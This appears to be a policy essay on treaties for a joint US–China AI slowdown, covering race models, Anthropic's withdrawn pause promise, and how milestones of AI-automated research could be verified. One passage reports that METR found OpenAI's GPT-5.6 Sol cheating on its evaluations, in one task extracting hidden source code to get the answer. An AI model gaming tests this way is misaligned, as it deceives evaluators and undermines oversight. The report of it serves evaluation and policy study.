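In *Import AI 468*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark concludes from the paper that a slowdown will need ways to share information and tools to verify it, and he compares this with nuclear arms control. He is right about very good verification, but the paper's result is less encouraging about partial verification. An inspection system might be just good enough to make each government wait for proof before halting its own laboratories. Negotiators could reduce the incentive to wait by putting inspectors in place before the halt and by treating a delay to await confirmation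 as a breach.

In the model, the advantage of joint activation over a self-binding trigger is greatest where monitoring is poor. A self-binding trigger makes the leader stop first, which takes far more trust than stopping together when detection is slow, but less when detection is fast.

These percentages are not estimates for AI. The example assumes a hazard so high that one unit of racing carries a 63 percent chance of disaster, which is why so little trust is enough. It also assumes that the two firms start even.

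### If either side can start again

A pause in AI development need not be permanent, since a government that halts a training run can usually restart it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models firms that can change their speed at any time. In the model, safety research advances at a fixed pace, and disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. Once a pacing firm has caught up with safety research, it advances at the same pace.

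When the hazard is low, the firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so neither wants to stop and the fear of stopping alone doesn't arise. When the hazard is high, always racing is not an equilibrium, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Between these levels, racing and pacing are both equilibria. In one example from this middle range, a firm with a small lead faces a rival that always races. Racing at once is worth 0.3448 to the leader, and slowing down first is worth 0.3396. The leader keeps racing to avoid a loss of about 1.5 percent, so a firm can fear stopping alone even when it would lose little by it.

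The freedom to restart also provides some enforcement. Fudenberg and Koh show that, in a wide range of cases, firms can sustain permanent pacing if and only if it is worth more to each of them than racing together. The firms sustain it by each threatening to race forever if the other breaks away.

A right to withdraw when the other side cheats could sustain a treaty between states in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the payoffs in the second table arrive every month for a year. A state collects 36 points if it and its rival both comply throughout. If it cheats from the start and its rival discovers this after three months and resumes racing, it gets 4 points a month for three months and 1 point a month for nine, a total of 21. If discovery takes ten months, it gets 42. Cheating breaks even when discovery takes eight months. The right to withdraw can therefore partly deter cheating, as a penalty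 would, provided that discovery comes early and the months of secret racing don't produce a decisive advantage.

### When the players are states

Both papers by Fudenberg and Koh are about firms that maximise profits. Each has a footnote suggesting that the results may also apply to competition between the United States and China. But states have different things to lose than firms do, and some of these stakes have opposing effects.

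A company that stops alone may lose its market, while a state that stops alone may fear that its rival will be able to disable its defences. If the payoff for stopping alone in the assurance game is −3 instead of 0, the confidence a state needs that its rival will also stop rises from 50 to 80 percent. A government might therefore accept the clause for a civilian technology but refuse it for a military one.

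*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates a 2016 race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which competitors choose how safely to develop a powerful technology and the winner's level of safety determines the risk of disaster. The model's "enmity" parameter measures how bad a competitor considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. At full enmity, the two are equally bad. Such a state gains nothing from letting its rival win safely, so it will take large risks to avoid losing. Shareholders of rival companies, by contrast, would usually prefer a competitor's success to a catastrophe, even if the companies are hostile to each other.

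However, a state bears losses that a company can ignore. In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, a disaster costs firms only their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to society, which a government answerable for its population has more reason to do.

Having fewer players may also help. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a critical number of firms, the firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them. Two governments could reduce a race among many firms to one between two players, but only if they really control their own companies and only while no serious competitor appears elsewhere.

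No court can enforce a contract between states, but states have means of enforcement that companies lack. Fudenberg and Koh mention proposals by Hendrycks and colleagues and by the AI Futures Project to sustain cooperation between the United States and China by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres. Such a threat would make racing alone less valuable, but it would be a dangerous way to enforce a safety treaty because a mistaken accusation could lead to an attack.

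States also have to trust each other's future governments. The milestone might not be reached until years after the treaty is signed, and by then a government that meant to comply may have lost power to one that never would. A negotiator in Beijing who believed everything the present American administration promised would still have to consider whether the next one would comply.

### Starting together in law and in fact

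A clause can set the day on which two governments must halt their companies' training runs, but neither government can see that day whether the other's data centres have stopped. Each may therefore still fear being the only one to comply, even though both are bound at once. Under the illustrative clause, a state that complies on time could be alone in doing so for the two weeks before inspectors arrive, or for much longer if its rival has an undeclared site.

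Doubt about whether a rival's announcement is honest can be enough to undo the agreement. Suppose a government is 95 percent sure that its rival will announce a halt, but thinks such an announcement has only an even chance of being honest. It should then put the chance of a real halt at 47.5 percent. That is just below the 50 percent it needs in the assurance game to halt as well, so it will race.

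Each government also has to consider what the other expects. If State A is certain of State B's good intentions but believes that B puts only a 40 percent chance on A complying, A should expect B to race and should race too, even though both would prefer to stop. Secret intelligence can't solve this by itself, because satellite images showing that B has halted would reassure A, but B would still need evidence about A. Inspections that both sides can watch therefore help the treaty more than better spying by one side.

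Domestic law can cause states to halt on different dates even when all of them act in good faith. One government may be able to halt its companies by decree, while companies in another country ask a court to suspend the order. To the state that halted quickly, an honest delay of three weeks looks much the same as cheating.

Fudenberg and Koh's September paper includes a version in which each firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed lag, as happens when a company uses a model internally before releasing it. The lag lets a firm build a lead before its rival can respond. When the hazard is low, firms cannot sustain pacing however short the lag is. They can sustain it with any lag when the hazard is high, and at intermediate levels they can do so only if the lag does not exceed a maximum.

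The longest tolerable detection lag can be very sensitive to the danger. With values from one of the paper's examples and a constant hazard, lowering the hazard from 0.9 to 0.6 cuts that lag from about 0.61 units of time to about 0.09, so detection must be about seven times as fast. A government that is only moderately worried about automated AI research would therefore need far better verification than one that is very worried.

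Unlike *Racing to Ruin*, this lag result has no middle region in which faster news makes cooperation harder. Its firms can resume after stopping, and they don't suspect each other of being crazy. Real governments can also resume a training run, but they may well suspect each other of being crazy. The evidence therefore favours fast detection, though the worry remains that governments will wait to see who stops first.

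Negotiators could also divide the halt into steps, with each side cutting its large training runs by a tenth and waiting for confirmation that the others have done the same before cutting further. A state that cut alone would then have given up only a tenth of its large training runs. The halt would take longer, which is a serious drawback if automated research is advancing quickly.

### Anthropic's promise to pause alone

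Competitors may take more risks when they fear losing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that a player's position in the race and the opponent's behaviour were associated with unsafe choices. But these findings came from exploratory analyses that the researchers had not preregistered. The race was also short, and a player's risky choices endangered only that player. An industry case is more informative, because a company promised to stop even if others did not, and then withdrew the promise.

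Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, contained if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain level of capability, Anthropic would apply stricter safeguards, and if it couldn't put them in place in time, it would pause development and deployment. In treaty terms this was a self-binding trigger, since it applied to Anthropic whatever its competitors did.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the company's promise to pause. The policy attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which everyone would benefit from shared restraint but nobody wants to go first. If one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research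 on the most advanced models. An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

By the policy's own account, the situation it describes had not yet arisen. Anthropic changed its promise because of what it expected its rivals to do, and the fear in the argument is supposed to work the same way.

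An appendix sets out when Anthropic would still hold back. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. Anthropic makes no such promise for when it is level with a reckless competitor, which is where a joint activation clause would be most useful.

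Besides this fear, Anthropic's announcement (2026) cited a political climate hostile to regulation and capability thresholds that had turned out to be more ambiguous than expected. A single company might also be unable to put some of the safeguards in place. For example, the announcement cites a security standard meant to stop the most capable state attackers, and meeting it would probably require help from national security agencies.

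Critics reply that the fear of stopping alone is also a convenient excuse, because a company that never wanted to pause can always point to a competitor that hasn't. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund accept that the collective action problem is real and think it better for Anthropic to admit its constraints than to leave in place a promise it won't honour. But they worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They also argue that if Anthropic believes its own reasoning, it should push harder for regulation that would bind everyone, and that it could have made more promises that didn't depend on its rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

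The old promise was weaker than many people supposed. Williams and Freund point to an escape clause in a footnote, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors didn't have similar ones. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) defends the revision he led, saying that the company had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might do so in these circumstances. These points weaken the charge that Anthropic broke a promise, but they also mean that Anthropic never fully tested what happens to a company bound to stop even if its competitors don't.

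In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports that many outside observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments and now expect it to make no safety effort that would interfere much with its business plans. He also asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. If many people in the industry reason this way, a withdrawn promise gives everyone else more reason to fear being bound first.

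States can make the same excuse. The economist Kenneth Rogoff writes on interest.co.nz that American technology firms' principal argument against regulation is that the United States would lose ground to China. He answers that a permanent race is a recipe for disaster if China can eventually copy or steal each breakthrough, and that lasting safety will need some international cooperation. A firm can make this argument because it believes it, because regulation would cost it money, or both.

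A party's actions are better evidence of whether its fear is real than how often it mentions that fear. A party that would stop if others did should want rules and inspections that make the others stop. Amodei called for slowing frontier development in September 2026, and the heads of several rival companies soon supported him. This is consistent with a real fear of slowing down alone. It is also consistent with a commercial motive, since Fudenberg and Koh note that critics expect government intervention to protect established firms and their profits.

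Being offered a joint activation clause would test a government's sincerity more than making a speech does. A government that has said it can't stop because its rival won't would have to accept the clause or find another objection. The obvious objection is that nobody can verify the rival's compliance, and given the tools available in 2026, a government could raise it sincerely.

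## Deciding whether a milestone has been crossed

If inspectors wrongly concluded that a Chinese laboratory had crossed the milestone, a joint activation clause would also halt American laboratories, where they had found nothing. Every party therefore bears the risk of mistakes about every other party. Suppose a secretariat tests each of two states every three months, and 2 percent of its tests wrongly report a crossing. Over five years, a state that must halt only on its own results has a 33 percent chance of at least one needless halt. If a reported crossing in either state halts both, the chance rises to 55 percent.

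A missed crossing also does more harm, because it leaves every state free to carry on. Demanding stronger proof makes needless halts rarer but missed crossings more common, so the parties would want a milestone they can measure fairly precisely. Publications from AI companies and outside evaluators in 2026 show how hard that is.

### Three milestones and the record of 2026

The table compares real readings with placeholder thresholds for three possible milestones: a share of research led by AI, a doubling of the pace of progress, and a length of task.

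| Milestone | Published reading | Would it have activated a treaty? | On whose word |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI leads a quarter of a laboratory's research | 26 percent in August | Yes | Anthropic's |
| AI leads half of a laboratory's research | 26 percent in August | No | Anthropic's |
| AI has doubled the pace of progress | Below 2 times in August, around 2 times in November | Disputed | Anthropic's, then METR's |
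| AI does 40-hour tasks alone | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours in June | Depends on how the treaty treats cheating | METR's, with access from OpenAI |
| AI does research tasks of a few days under human direction | Goal reached in September | Yes | OpenAI's |

To measure the share of its research done by AI, Anthropic uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works alone. At AL4, AI "leads" under human supervision. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, and that none of the work reached AL5.

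Other measures give very different shares. Anthropic said in June that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. By August, AI was at least collaborating on more than 90 percent of the research work, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. A treaty that required only that AI be "doing half of the research" would have activated under either of these measures, but not under the share of work that AI led.

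Anthropic built its index from Slack messages and other internal records, so nobody outside the company could repeat the count. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, reports that the company urged other developers to publish similar figures using a public method, so that people could compare them. OpenAI reported that month in a different unit, the agent-workday (eight hours of running time by an AI agent). Its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, a ratio that doesn't convert into a share of work that AI leads.

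A doubling of the pace is closer to what people fear, and Anthropic's own policy already has such a threshold. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects its capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause.

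In August Anthropic judged that it had not crossed the milestone. Its public Risk Report said that AI had made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR read. Its central estimate of the speedup was just below two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

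The estimates then rose. Anthropic gave at least 1.5 in its September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in that for Haiku 5.5, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The benchmark estimate behind this was 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

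A best estimate of 1.9 would have activated a treaty that required only a serious chance of a doubling, but not one that required the estimate to reach 2. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold.

Whether a milestone has been crossed can also depend on what caused the acceleration. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of it. If that share applies to the extra 0.9, AI alone accounts for a pace of about 1.7 times the old one, and the total would have to reach 2.25 times before AI's part amounted to a doubling. Anthropic's looser wording requires only a plausible cause, which avoids this calculation. A treaty would have to choose between measuring AI's share and accepting a plausible cause.

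Negotiators would also have to specify what must double. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the latest internal model let them work up to 12 times as fast, though METR regarded these answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Cotra shows how such a figure could fit with progress that only doubles. Capabilities improve through more training compute and through better methods. Since compute growth had not sped up, a doubling of progress would require methods to improve more than twice as fast, perhaps 2 to 3 times. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments, and if these matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times. Later discoveries are harder to make, which brings her very rough estimate to 10. A milestone based on researchers' productivity would therefore probably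 be crossed long before one based on progress.

The usual measure of how long a task a model can complete is METR's "time horizon". This is the time a skilled person would need for the longest tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The model's horizon is 11.3 hours if METR counts cheating as failure, 71 hours (with an interval from 13 to 11,400) if it discards those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. The model would have crossed a 40-hour milestone under the second and third rules but not the first, and METR considers none of the three figures robust. METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research,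 partly because of benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

OpenAI announced a milestone of its own on 6 September. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) said that "according to our measurements" the company had an automated research intern, meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This would not meet a milestone that required the system to work without human help, because over the previous six months people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

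All these readings concern American companies. If a treaty had set the milestone at the automation of a quarter of research, Chinese laboratories would have had to halt in September on the basis of Anthropic's own figure. The Chinese government's only evidence would have been the company's account of its internal records.

### What outsiders can see

Satellites can find data centres, and analysts can estimate how much power they use, but neither method shows whether people or models are choosing the experiments. For example, after OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in a week across the training workloads the company studied. Other models took up about 85 percent of the difference, so the total hardly changed, and monitoring electricity use probably would not have revealed the shift.

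Released models give a delayed picture of a company's progress. METR's estimate for Anthropic was higher than the one in the Haiku documentation because it included models the company had not released. Epoch AI's independent benchmarking, which had shown no recent speed-up as of August, could not include those models.

IFP finds that US federal and state laws impose minimal requirements to publish figures on research automation. California and New York require frontier companies to publish safety frameworks that cover internal use, but neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the July break-out. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in June, comes closer to what a treaty would need because it would require a report when an internal model had shown, unprompted, that it could materially accelerate or automate AI research.

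IFP wants US intelligence agencies to collect information about Chinese laboratories from regulators, executives, research leads and IT systems. This could tell the US government a great deal, but under a joint clause it would also need to convince the other parties or a neutral body, and governments usually can't show others evidence that came from a spy or an intercepted message.

Inspectors could get evidence that everyone accepts, but they might also learn too much. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) argue that an arms agreement needs inspection close enough to assure each state that its rival is complying, but not so close that it threatens the inspected state's security. Sometimes no level of inspection does both, and the states keep arming even though each would prefer a deal. One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, where the government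 feared that proving it had disarmed would expose it to attack.

Anthropic's dealings with METR show how secrecy could make an AI milestone hard to verify. METR says that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what was driving the speed-up risked handing others a roadmap. He may well be right about the roadmap, because the best proof that AI has doubled a laboratory's pace is an account of how it did so, and a rival could use that account to catch up.

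The trade-off between sharing information and gaining restraint is harsher under a milestone clause than in an ordinary arms treaty. To detect the milestone, the parties must inspect each other before it is reached, while they are all still free to race. The leading state would be giving away information and getting no restraint in return, perhaps for years.

Some measures expose less than others. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an interface, without needing the model's weights. But a test of one model cannot show how much of a laboratory's research that model does. Alternatively, inspectors could see everything and tell the parties only whether the laboratory had crossed the milestone. METR's terms with Anthropic were a limited version of this, since METR could publish its highest-level conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted evidence. Everyone else then had to trust METR,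 and a government deciding whether to halt its own laboratories would find that much harder than an ordinary reader does.

### Who can start the clause and who can stop it

If the treaty leaves declaration to the crossing state, that state can force activation by declaring a crossing or block it by staying silent. Its government may not really control that decision, because it depends on what its companies tell it. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because of the small sample and the framing of a staff survey. In November METR judged that the public August report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A government relying on either report could miss a crossing even if the report was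 honest.

Legal penalties might make declarations more reliable. Cotra notes that Anthropic said in the filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" its doubling threshold. US law punishes companies that mislead investors in such filings, and a treaty could require similar penalties for misleading a government. Companies facing liability tend to list even unlikely risks, though, so penalizing only the failure to declare would also produce some false alarms.

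If other parties can accuse a state of crossing the milestone, that state can no longer block activation by staying silent. If an accusation alone activates the clause, any party can force a halt. If the accuser must prove its case, the accused state can block activation by refusing access, unless the treaty counts refusal as evidence of a crossing.

The illustrative clause gave a secretariat 21 days to judge an accusation, which now looks far too short. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which had invited it in, and used about fifteen interviews and staff time equal to about two and a half full-time people. Even so, METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. A secretariat facing an unwilling laboratory would need to already have the laboratory's records before anyone made an accusation.

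If an outside panel decides, its appointment and voting rules affect who can block or force activation. If each state appoints half the members and a majority must agree, either side's appointees can block activation. Adding a neutral chair would let the chair and one side's appointees force activation, and the two governments would fight over who becomes chair. A panel with discretion may also decline to act, as the International Energy Agency did after Sweden's request in 1979.

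The treaty should specify how sure the panel must be that a milestone has been crossed. If missing a real crossing would be three times as bad as halting needlessly, the panel should activate the clause whenever it puts the chance of a crossing above 25 percent. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. A government worried about losing control of AI would want the lower threshold, and one that thinks the danger is exaggerated would want a much higher one, so governments that disagree about the risk would also disagree about the standard of proof.

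Evaluators who already work inside the laboratory would not need weeks to catch up. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic has promised to embed people from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to its own employees'. The article describes METR's assessment as separate from this plan. Such evaluators could force a treaty clause to activate if the treaty counted their finding as a notice.

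The company could still block evaluators through the terms of access. In June, OpenAI had a legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but it also warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. The later terms with Anthropic were better, but treaty evaluators would also need the right to tell every party whether the laboratory had crossed the milestone, without approval from the company or its government.

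The evaluators' nationality would also be a problem. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to place staff inside American companies. They could warn the US government, but China would have little reason to believe them if they reported that no milestone had been crossed. China would want neutral or Chinese evaluators inside the companies, and the companies would worry about what those evaluators learned.

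### False activation

A state that is behind might trigger the clause just to stop the leader, either by accusing the leader of crossing the milestone or by claiming to have crossed it itself. Suppose the leader would lose 10 points from a halt and the follower would lose 2, and the follower values each point the leader loses at half a point. The follower would then gain 5 points and lose 2 by triggering the clause.

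When a trigger binds only the state that crosses the milestone, a state has no reason to falsely claim that it has crossed. Under a joint clause, the same claim would halt every party. Such a lie is easy to overlook because people tend to believe a government that reports something to its own disadvantage, so the secretariat would have to check states' reports about themselves as carefully as accusations against others.

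Under the illustrative clause, a small laboratory could let weak models run pointless experiments unreviewed for 30 days and then truthfully report a crossing. The United States would then have to halt its largest training runs, even though the laboratory posed no danger.

Negotiators could close this loophole by adding a minimum standard, such as requiring the project's models to also match the best publicly available ones. A project that is far behind would not meet this standard. But the standard would give a leader another figure to dispute, and a laboratory might deliberately stay just below it.

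Another remedy is to require a state to halt as soon as it declares that it has crossed the milestone, and to bind the other parties only after inspectors confirm the crossing. This would discourage false claims, but an honest leader would have to stop alone while it waited for the inspectors, which is the situation the joint clause is supposed to prevent. If confirmation took as long as METR's work at Anthropic, the leader would wait nearly three months.

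The treaty could suspend a party's right to accuse after a failed accusation, but honest accusations will also fail when the evidence is as uncertain as it was in 2026. A government with a good but secret source might stay silent to avoid risking its right to accuse later. The parties could probably safely impose no more than a modest penalty for failed accusations, with a heavier one for fabricated evidence.

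### When a party rejects the notice

Every procedure needs a default for when the parties can't agree. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had one that strongly favoured activation. Under the deal, Iran limited its nuclear programme and the UN Security Council lifted sanctions. Resolution 2231, which put the deal into effect at the UN, contained a "snapback". If a participant notified the Council of significant non-performance, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so a single participant with a veto could force activation even if most of the Council objected.

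France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions on Iran lifted got four of the fifteen Security Council votes, and a week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also failed. Under the text of Resolution 2231, every UN member again had to apply the sanctions from 28 September.

Russia and China denied this, arguing that the three European states had breached the deal themselves and skipped its dispute procedure, so their notice had no legal effect. In October they joined Iran in declaring that Resolution 2231 had expired on schedule. A similar dispute arose in 2020, when the United States claimed to trigger the snapback two years after leaving the deal. Most Council members rejected that claim, and the UN did not restore the sanctions.

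The default prevented Russia and China from vetoing the return of sanctions, but it couldn't make them apply those sanctions. The European states could accept this because their own sanctions hurt Iran whether or not Moscow joined in. A joint activation clause offers no similar benefit to a state that acts alone. If the United States gave notice and China called it invalid, only American laboratories would halt, and Washington would have strong reason to let them resume.

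The comparison isn't exact, because the European states mainly burdened Iran, whereas a state that activates a joint clause must also restrain itself. That makes its notice harder to dismiss as a hostile act. This advantage is smallest when the state giving notice is a follower that would give up little by restraining itself.

The objections in the Iranian case concerned who was entitled to give notice and which steps had to come first. An AI treaty could leave less room for such objections by naming the parties and evaluators who may give notice and requiring no earlier steps. It could also require every party to halt on a properly signed notice and argue about the facts afterwards, as the emergency rule in the annotated draft treaty does. A government could still ignore the notice, but it would then be in open breach, and the others could resume without having to prove anything about its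 laboratories.

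## Equal obligations when one state is far ahead

Equal obligations can mean equal wording or equal effect, and the further apart two states are, the harder it is to have both. Suppose both governments accept the notice that the milestone has been reached and halt on the agreed day. If the clause forbids training runs above a certain size, a country whose largest runs are well below that size loses nothing. If it requires every laboratory to stay at its present level, both countries lose the same months of progress, but one remains behind the other during that time.

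### A lead of eight months and a stop of twelve

Suppose the leading state is eight months ahead when it reaches the milestone, and a clause then restrains every party for twelve months. Both states have advanced at the same pace until then, so their progress can be measured in months at that pace. When the restraint begins, the follower is at 0 and the leader is at 8.

Under a freeze, neither state moves, and the lead is still eight months at the end.

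A one-year ceiling at the leader's level lets the follower catch up. At its old pace, the follower reaches the ceiling after eight months, and the two states are level for the last four. But part of that pace may have come from copying the leader. If the follower can no longer copy and needs fourteen months to catch up, it will have covered about 6.9 of the original eight months' distance when the year ends. The rest would take two more months at its new pace, or about one at its old pace.

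Under a rate limit of half speed, the follower needs sixteen months to reach the level at which the leader started, so it doesn't get there before the year ends. Both states make six months of progress during the year, so the distance between them doesn't change, although the follower would need twice as long to cover it at half speed as at full speed.

| Rule for the twelve months | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Gap at the end |
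|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Ceiling, follower keeps its old pace | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Ceiling, follower can no longer copy | 0 | 6.9 | 1.1 |
| Rate limit at half speed | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| No limit, both at the old pace | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| No limit, leader twice as fast | 24 | 12 | 20 |

The last row is included because the leader may speed up once AI does its research. If its pace doubles and there is no freeze, its lead grows from eight months to twenty within a year. A follower that compares a freeze only with the present sees that it must stay in second place, but without the freeze it could fall another twelve months behind.

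Negotiators would have to specify whose pace a rate limit is based on. Limiting each state to half its own pace slows both states, while a single limit for everyone, set at the pace before the leader accelerated, restrains only the leader.

A freeze would be the hardest of these rules to keep. It needs a separate baseline for each state and proof that neither has moved from it, whereas a ceiling needs one agreed level. The follower could still learn from models that the leader released before the freeze, usually by distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. IFP notes that distillation takes very little computing power of the copier's own, so inspectors watching for large training runs could easily miss it. The follower might therefore slowly catch up with the leader, and the freeze would then work like a ceiling.

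The ceiling raises a more basic problem for the joint activation clause. If the ceiling is set at the milestone itself, the clause restrains a distant follower's progress no more than a self-binding trigger would. Under either rule, a follower eight months behind could keep advancing until it reached the milestone and would then have to stop. The joint clause does bring some duties forward, such as admitting inspectors, but the leader must still stand still for those eight months while its rival advances, which the clause was supposed to prevent.

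A joint ceiling may even restrain the follower less than a self-binding treaty would. If the follower reaches the milestone eight months after the leader and a self-binding treaty gives each state its own twelve-month pause, the leader stops from month 0 to month 12 and the follower from month 8 to month 20. The leader then regains its eight-month lead. Under a joint ceiling with one common end date, both states restart in month 12 from the same level.

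The earlier illustrative clause is close to a ceiling, because Annex A sets one training size for every party. The halt would hardly affect a trailing state whose training runs are below that size.

### How far ahead the United States is

The United States leads in every published estimate from 2026. These estimates compare test scores or computing power.

Epoch AI tracks how far Chinese models trail American ones using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since 2023, every model at the frontier has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to fourteen. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses this as a guide but estimates that the true lead is about two months longer, because Epoch AI dates models by their public release. American companies often keep their best models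 in house for months, while there is evidence that Chinese laboratories release theirs quickly.

IFP estimates that the United States leads China by about eight months and attributes the lead to computing power, of which it thinks the United States has about ten times as much. ChinaTalk describes a more detailed IFP estimate, which starts from a sixteen-to-one ratio in computing power between the top American and Chinese laboratories. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that ratio alone should give a lead of about thirteen months. IFP then estimates that distillation shortens the lead by about six and a half months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares the effect of distillation to giving the Chinese companies four times as many chips.

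By those numbers, a rough rule is that each doubling of the ratio adds a little over three months of lead, since sixteen is four doublings and the lead is thirteen months. Four times as many chips would then give a lead of six and a half months, which agrees with the estimate for distillation. If the rule holds, an American laboratory that gave up half its computing power would eventually lose about three months of its lead. ChinaTalk therefore thinks the United States would lose less ground through restraint than many people expect.

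Later estimates are mostly similar. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* puts the gap at three to six months, and cites Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington organisation, for the estimate that it could almost double without distillation. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives the newest figure, from late November, reporting that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could push Chinese models up to nine months behind. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, reported in October that the gap had shrunk to around 3 percent, the lowest on record. This figure measures performance rather than time, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the others. If the best score rose by 5 percent a year, for instance, a 3 percent gap would equal about seven months.

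Claims about how long the lead could become are much less reliable. IFP's best case is more than two years. It expects tighter chip controls to add several months and, based on an industry estimate, an end to distillation to add about seven. On these figures, an eight-month lead would grow to two years only if both policies worked and the chip controls added at least nine months. Anthropic has also claimed that it may be possible to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, but it wants these policies and competes with the firms they would hold back, so its figure is better read as a goal than as a forecast.

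For a treaty, the present gap matters less than how it would change if the leader stopped. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) makes this argument and divides China's capabilities into those it produces at home and those it derives from the United States through means such as smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments and espionage. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if it couldn't follow so closely. A looser guess in the same debate is that China would need ten to fourteen months to reach the point where the United States had stopped. The fourteen-month case in the example is based on these figures.

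The slowdown might be smaller than that, because a leader that stops does not take back the models it has released. A follower eight months behind would still have much to copy, unless the companies cut off access. Anthropic says its recent measures have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects attackers to get around them.

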